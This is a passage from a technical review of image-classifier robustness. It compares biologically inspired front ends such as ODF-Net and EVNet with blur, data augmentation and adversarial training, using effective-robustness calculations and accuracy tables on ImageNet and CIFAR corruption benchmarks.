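| Impulse noise | +7.1 | +1.7 | +23.0 |
| Contrast | +7.1 | −7.3 | +7.5 |
| Snow | +4.5 | +5.1 | +3.9 |
| Defocus blur | +4.0 | +7.3 | +10.3 |
| Brightness | 0.0 | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| Fog | −3.6 | −6.8 | +1.9 |

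Among the corruptions in the table, glass blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation show the three largest gains for both ODF-Net and the low-pass filter, and both methods do worse on fog. Contrast is the clear exception to this similarity, and there ODF-Net also divides each edge map by its average, which a blur does not do. A simple reading is that ODF-Net relies less than a ResNet on the finest detail, and that its edge filters add little beyond the correction for contrast. This reading rests only on comparing patterns across two studies with different training. ODF-Net does have an advantage over the blur in that it lost no accuracy on clean pictures.

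The thesis also trained a network on grayscale images, which lowered accuracy on corrupted images to 66.2%. ODF-Net's gain therefore probably doesn't come from the grayscale copy that feeds its edge branch.

The low-pass result may not carry over to larger images. According to the thesis, ImageNet classifiers already ignore much of the highest-frequency detail, and the benefit could be specific to CIFAR-10. The same doubt applies to ODF-Net, whose results come only from CIFAR images.

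A network can get some of the benefit without any filter at test time. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj et al., 2025) starts training on heavily blurred pictures and then sharpens them, as an infant's eyesight sharpens. On CIFAR-10, the schedule has 13 passes with a blur of two pixels, 27 with one pixel and 160 with mostly sharp pictures, plus some blurred ones to preserve what the network learned from them. This reduced corruption error by up to 8.30% on CIFAR-10 and 4.43% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Four of the 15 corruptions are blurs, which makes the test somewhat easier for this method.

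Blur can also outperform a filter bank on adversarial images. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes R-Blur, a front end that has no bank of oriented filters and instead blurs images adaptively and removes some of their colour. In the best cases, it was 15 points more accurate than VOneNet's front end on adversarial images and seven points more accurate than adversarial training on common corruptions.

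### Effective robustness, with numbers

Front ends often lower clean accuracy, which complicates any comparison. Taori and colleagues deal with this by asking what an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy would score. They fit a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy under a shift from clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

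They pair it with relative robustness, which is simply how much the intervention changes the model's accuracy under the shift. A useful method should improve both.

Piper and colleagues' results make a convenient example. Three of their ordinary networks can stand in for the curve. CORnet-Z scored 53.2% on clean pictures and 18.0% on corrupted ones, EfficientNet-B0 scored 68.1% and 30.3%, and ResNet-50 scored 75.4% and 39.1%. Straight lines between these points give the "expected" column below. (Taori and colleagues used 78 models and a logit scale, so these figures are rough.)

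| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Expected | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVNet | 70.4% | 41.9% | 33.1% | +8.8 | +2.8 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.5% | 25.6% | +6.9 | −6.6 |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 76.0% | 52.6% | 39.8% | +12.8 | +13.5 |
| EVNet with PRIME | 72.0% | 53.2% | 35.0% | +18.2 | +14.1 |

Adversarial training has positive effective robustness, although it makes more mistakes than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both clean and corrupted pictures. In the last two rows, adding the EVNet front end to PRIME raises effective robustness by 5.4 points, but accuracy on corrupted pictures rises by only 0.6. The other 4.8 points come from a drop in clean accuracy, which lowers the corrupted accuracy that the curve predicts. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a front end changed how a network generalises, but someone choosing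 a classifier should look at the accuracies.

### From synthetic shifts to natural ones

In 2020, Taori and colleagues used effective robustness to test whether gains on altered images carry over to new photographs. Their main set of new photographs was ImageNetV2, collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's test set. Across the models outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

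Most of the robustness methods tested gave no benefit on new photographs. Training on much more data was the main exception, but the benefit was small and uneven. The best of these models reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, meaning that it did slightly worse on the new photographs than its accuracy on the original test set would predict.

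Gains were larger on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other depictions. Some models trained on extra data reached an effective robustness of 29.1 points, and a combination of two augmentation methods reached 11.2. Taori and colleagues therefore show that an average over corruptions is a poor guide to robustness on real pictures, but not that work on synthetic shifts is useless for them. EVNet's results are consistent with this, since it gained accuracy on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNet-Sketch.

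Gains on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) selects the filters whose outputs change least under corruption and makes flipped and shuffled copies of them during training. For an ordinary ResNet-50, this lowered AlexNet-normalised error by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on a second collection of corruptions, ImageNet-C̄. Adding the method to AugMix lowered error by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C̄. VGG19, however, improved more on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C. A hybrid tested only on ImageNet-C could likewise gain more or less on other corruptions.

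### How much augmentation adds

Augmentation is the hardest baseline for front ends to beat, because it adds no computation at test time and usually preserves accuracy on clean images. PRIME, for example, applies three separate chains of up to three random changes to each training image and blends the results with the original. The changes are a random filter, a smooth warp and a random colour curve. PRIME leaves out added noise because the benchmark's rules discourage training on it.

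The table shows plain accuracy on ImageNet. The first six rows come from the thesis and the last three from Piper and colleagues. DeepAugment uses neural networks to generate altered copies of the training pictures.

| Network | Clean | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 38.1% |
| with AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% |
| with DeepAugment | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| with PRIME | 77.0% | 55.0% |
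| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| with DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5% | 59.9% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 41.9% |
| VOneNet with PRIME | 74.0% | 53.4% |
| EVNet with PRIME | 72.0% | 53.2% |

Adding a second augmentation method to PRIME improved its score by 4.9 points, whereas adding the EVNet front end improved it by 0.6 in Piper and colleagues' experiments. PRIME alone scored 55.0% in the thesis and 52.6% in their experiments, a gap of 2.4 points, so the training recipe made four times as much difference as the front end. On the small images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PRIME raised accuracy under corruption by 15.8 and 16.3 points, while ODF-Net with a ResNet-18 raised it by 5.8 and 2.3.

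Adversarial training is a closer match for EVNet. In Piper and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 39.5% on changes of style and 31.3% under attack, slightly better than EVNet's 38.1% and 28.3%. But EVNet scored eight or nine points higher on clean and corrupted images. The front end looks like a reasonable alternative to adversarial training for someone concerned only with weak attacks.

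Newer networks have also raised the baseline. Yang and colleagues report AlexNet-normalised errors on ImageNet-C, which can't be compared with the accuracies above. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe 66.5, and ConvNeXt-base, a more recent CNN, 53.6, with 84.0% accuracy on clean pictures. The thesis reports the same 76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 51.3 for the one with DeepAugment and PRIME. So with two augmentation methods, an old network had about the same error on corrupted pictures as a much newer one, though its accuracy on clean pictures was still more than eight points lower.

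Even these baselines' scores vary with who trains them. AugMix has a normalised error of 72.8 in Yang and colleagues' table and 65.3 in the thesis, so a front end compared with the weaker version could look several points better than it is.

### The argument from scale

Many researchers would expect hand-designed stages to lose in the end, whatever the controls show. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes the usual argument that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken systems built on human knowledge. This happened in image classification after 2012. If a network has enough pictures to learn good filters, a fixed formula can at best match those filters, and it may discard useful information.

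Piper and colleagues reply that larger models do not become steadily more brain-like, and that networks with biological structure often resemble the visual cortex more closely than transformers do. This is a good reason to use such structure in models of the brain, but less reason to expect robustness from it, because in their own experiments the versions that matched V1 best were not the most robust.

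Adding training data has limits too. Taori and colleagues reduced ImageNet by factors of up to 32 and found that accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same, so more images of the same kind apparently don't help with a new kind. If a training set contains no night scenes, adding ten times as many daytime scenes does little to teach a network to ignore darkness, while a formula such as CIConv's still cancels it. A large collection from the internet probably includes night scenes, in which case the formula adds less. VOneNet, EVNet and ODF-Net all use CNNs trained on ImageNet or smaller collections, so their results don't establish what a front end would do for a large pretrained transformer.

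The case for fixed structure is strongest where data, labels or computing power are scarce. Scattering gained up to eight points with 500 labelled pictures, and FLEX-LBP, with 360 bytes of parameters, came close to a frozen ResNet-50 on textures. But the random-filter results raise the possibility that some of the scattering gain comes from freezing layers, since that limits overfitting whatever the filters contain, and overfitting is worst with few labels. Testing random filters on the same small training sets would show how much of the gain comes from the wavelets.

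The other alternative in this setting is a first stage pretrained on other data. In one such task from the thesis, the model judges from a photograph how full a cup or glass is. The dataset has about 10,000 pictures, and the test containers never appear in training. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet did best when its first block stayed frozen and the rest was trained on the new task, with accuracies of 78.3%, 65.6% and 82.3% on three splits. Adversarial training during the ImageNet stage raised these to 81.0%, 73.3% and 88.2%, although the strength of that training was chosen on the test pictures, which biases the results upward. Like a hand-designed front end, the frozen block needs no data from the new task, and a user can download it rather than design it.
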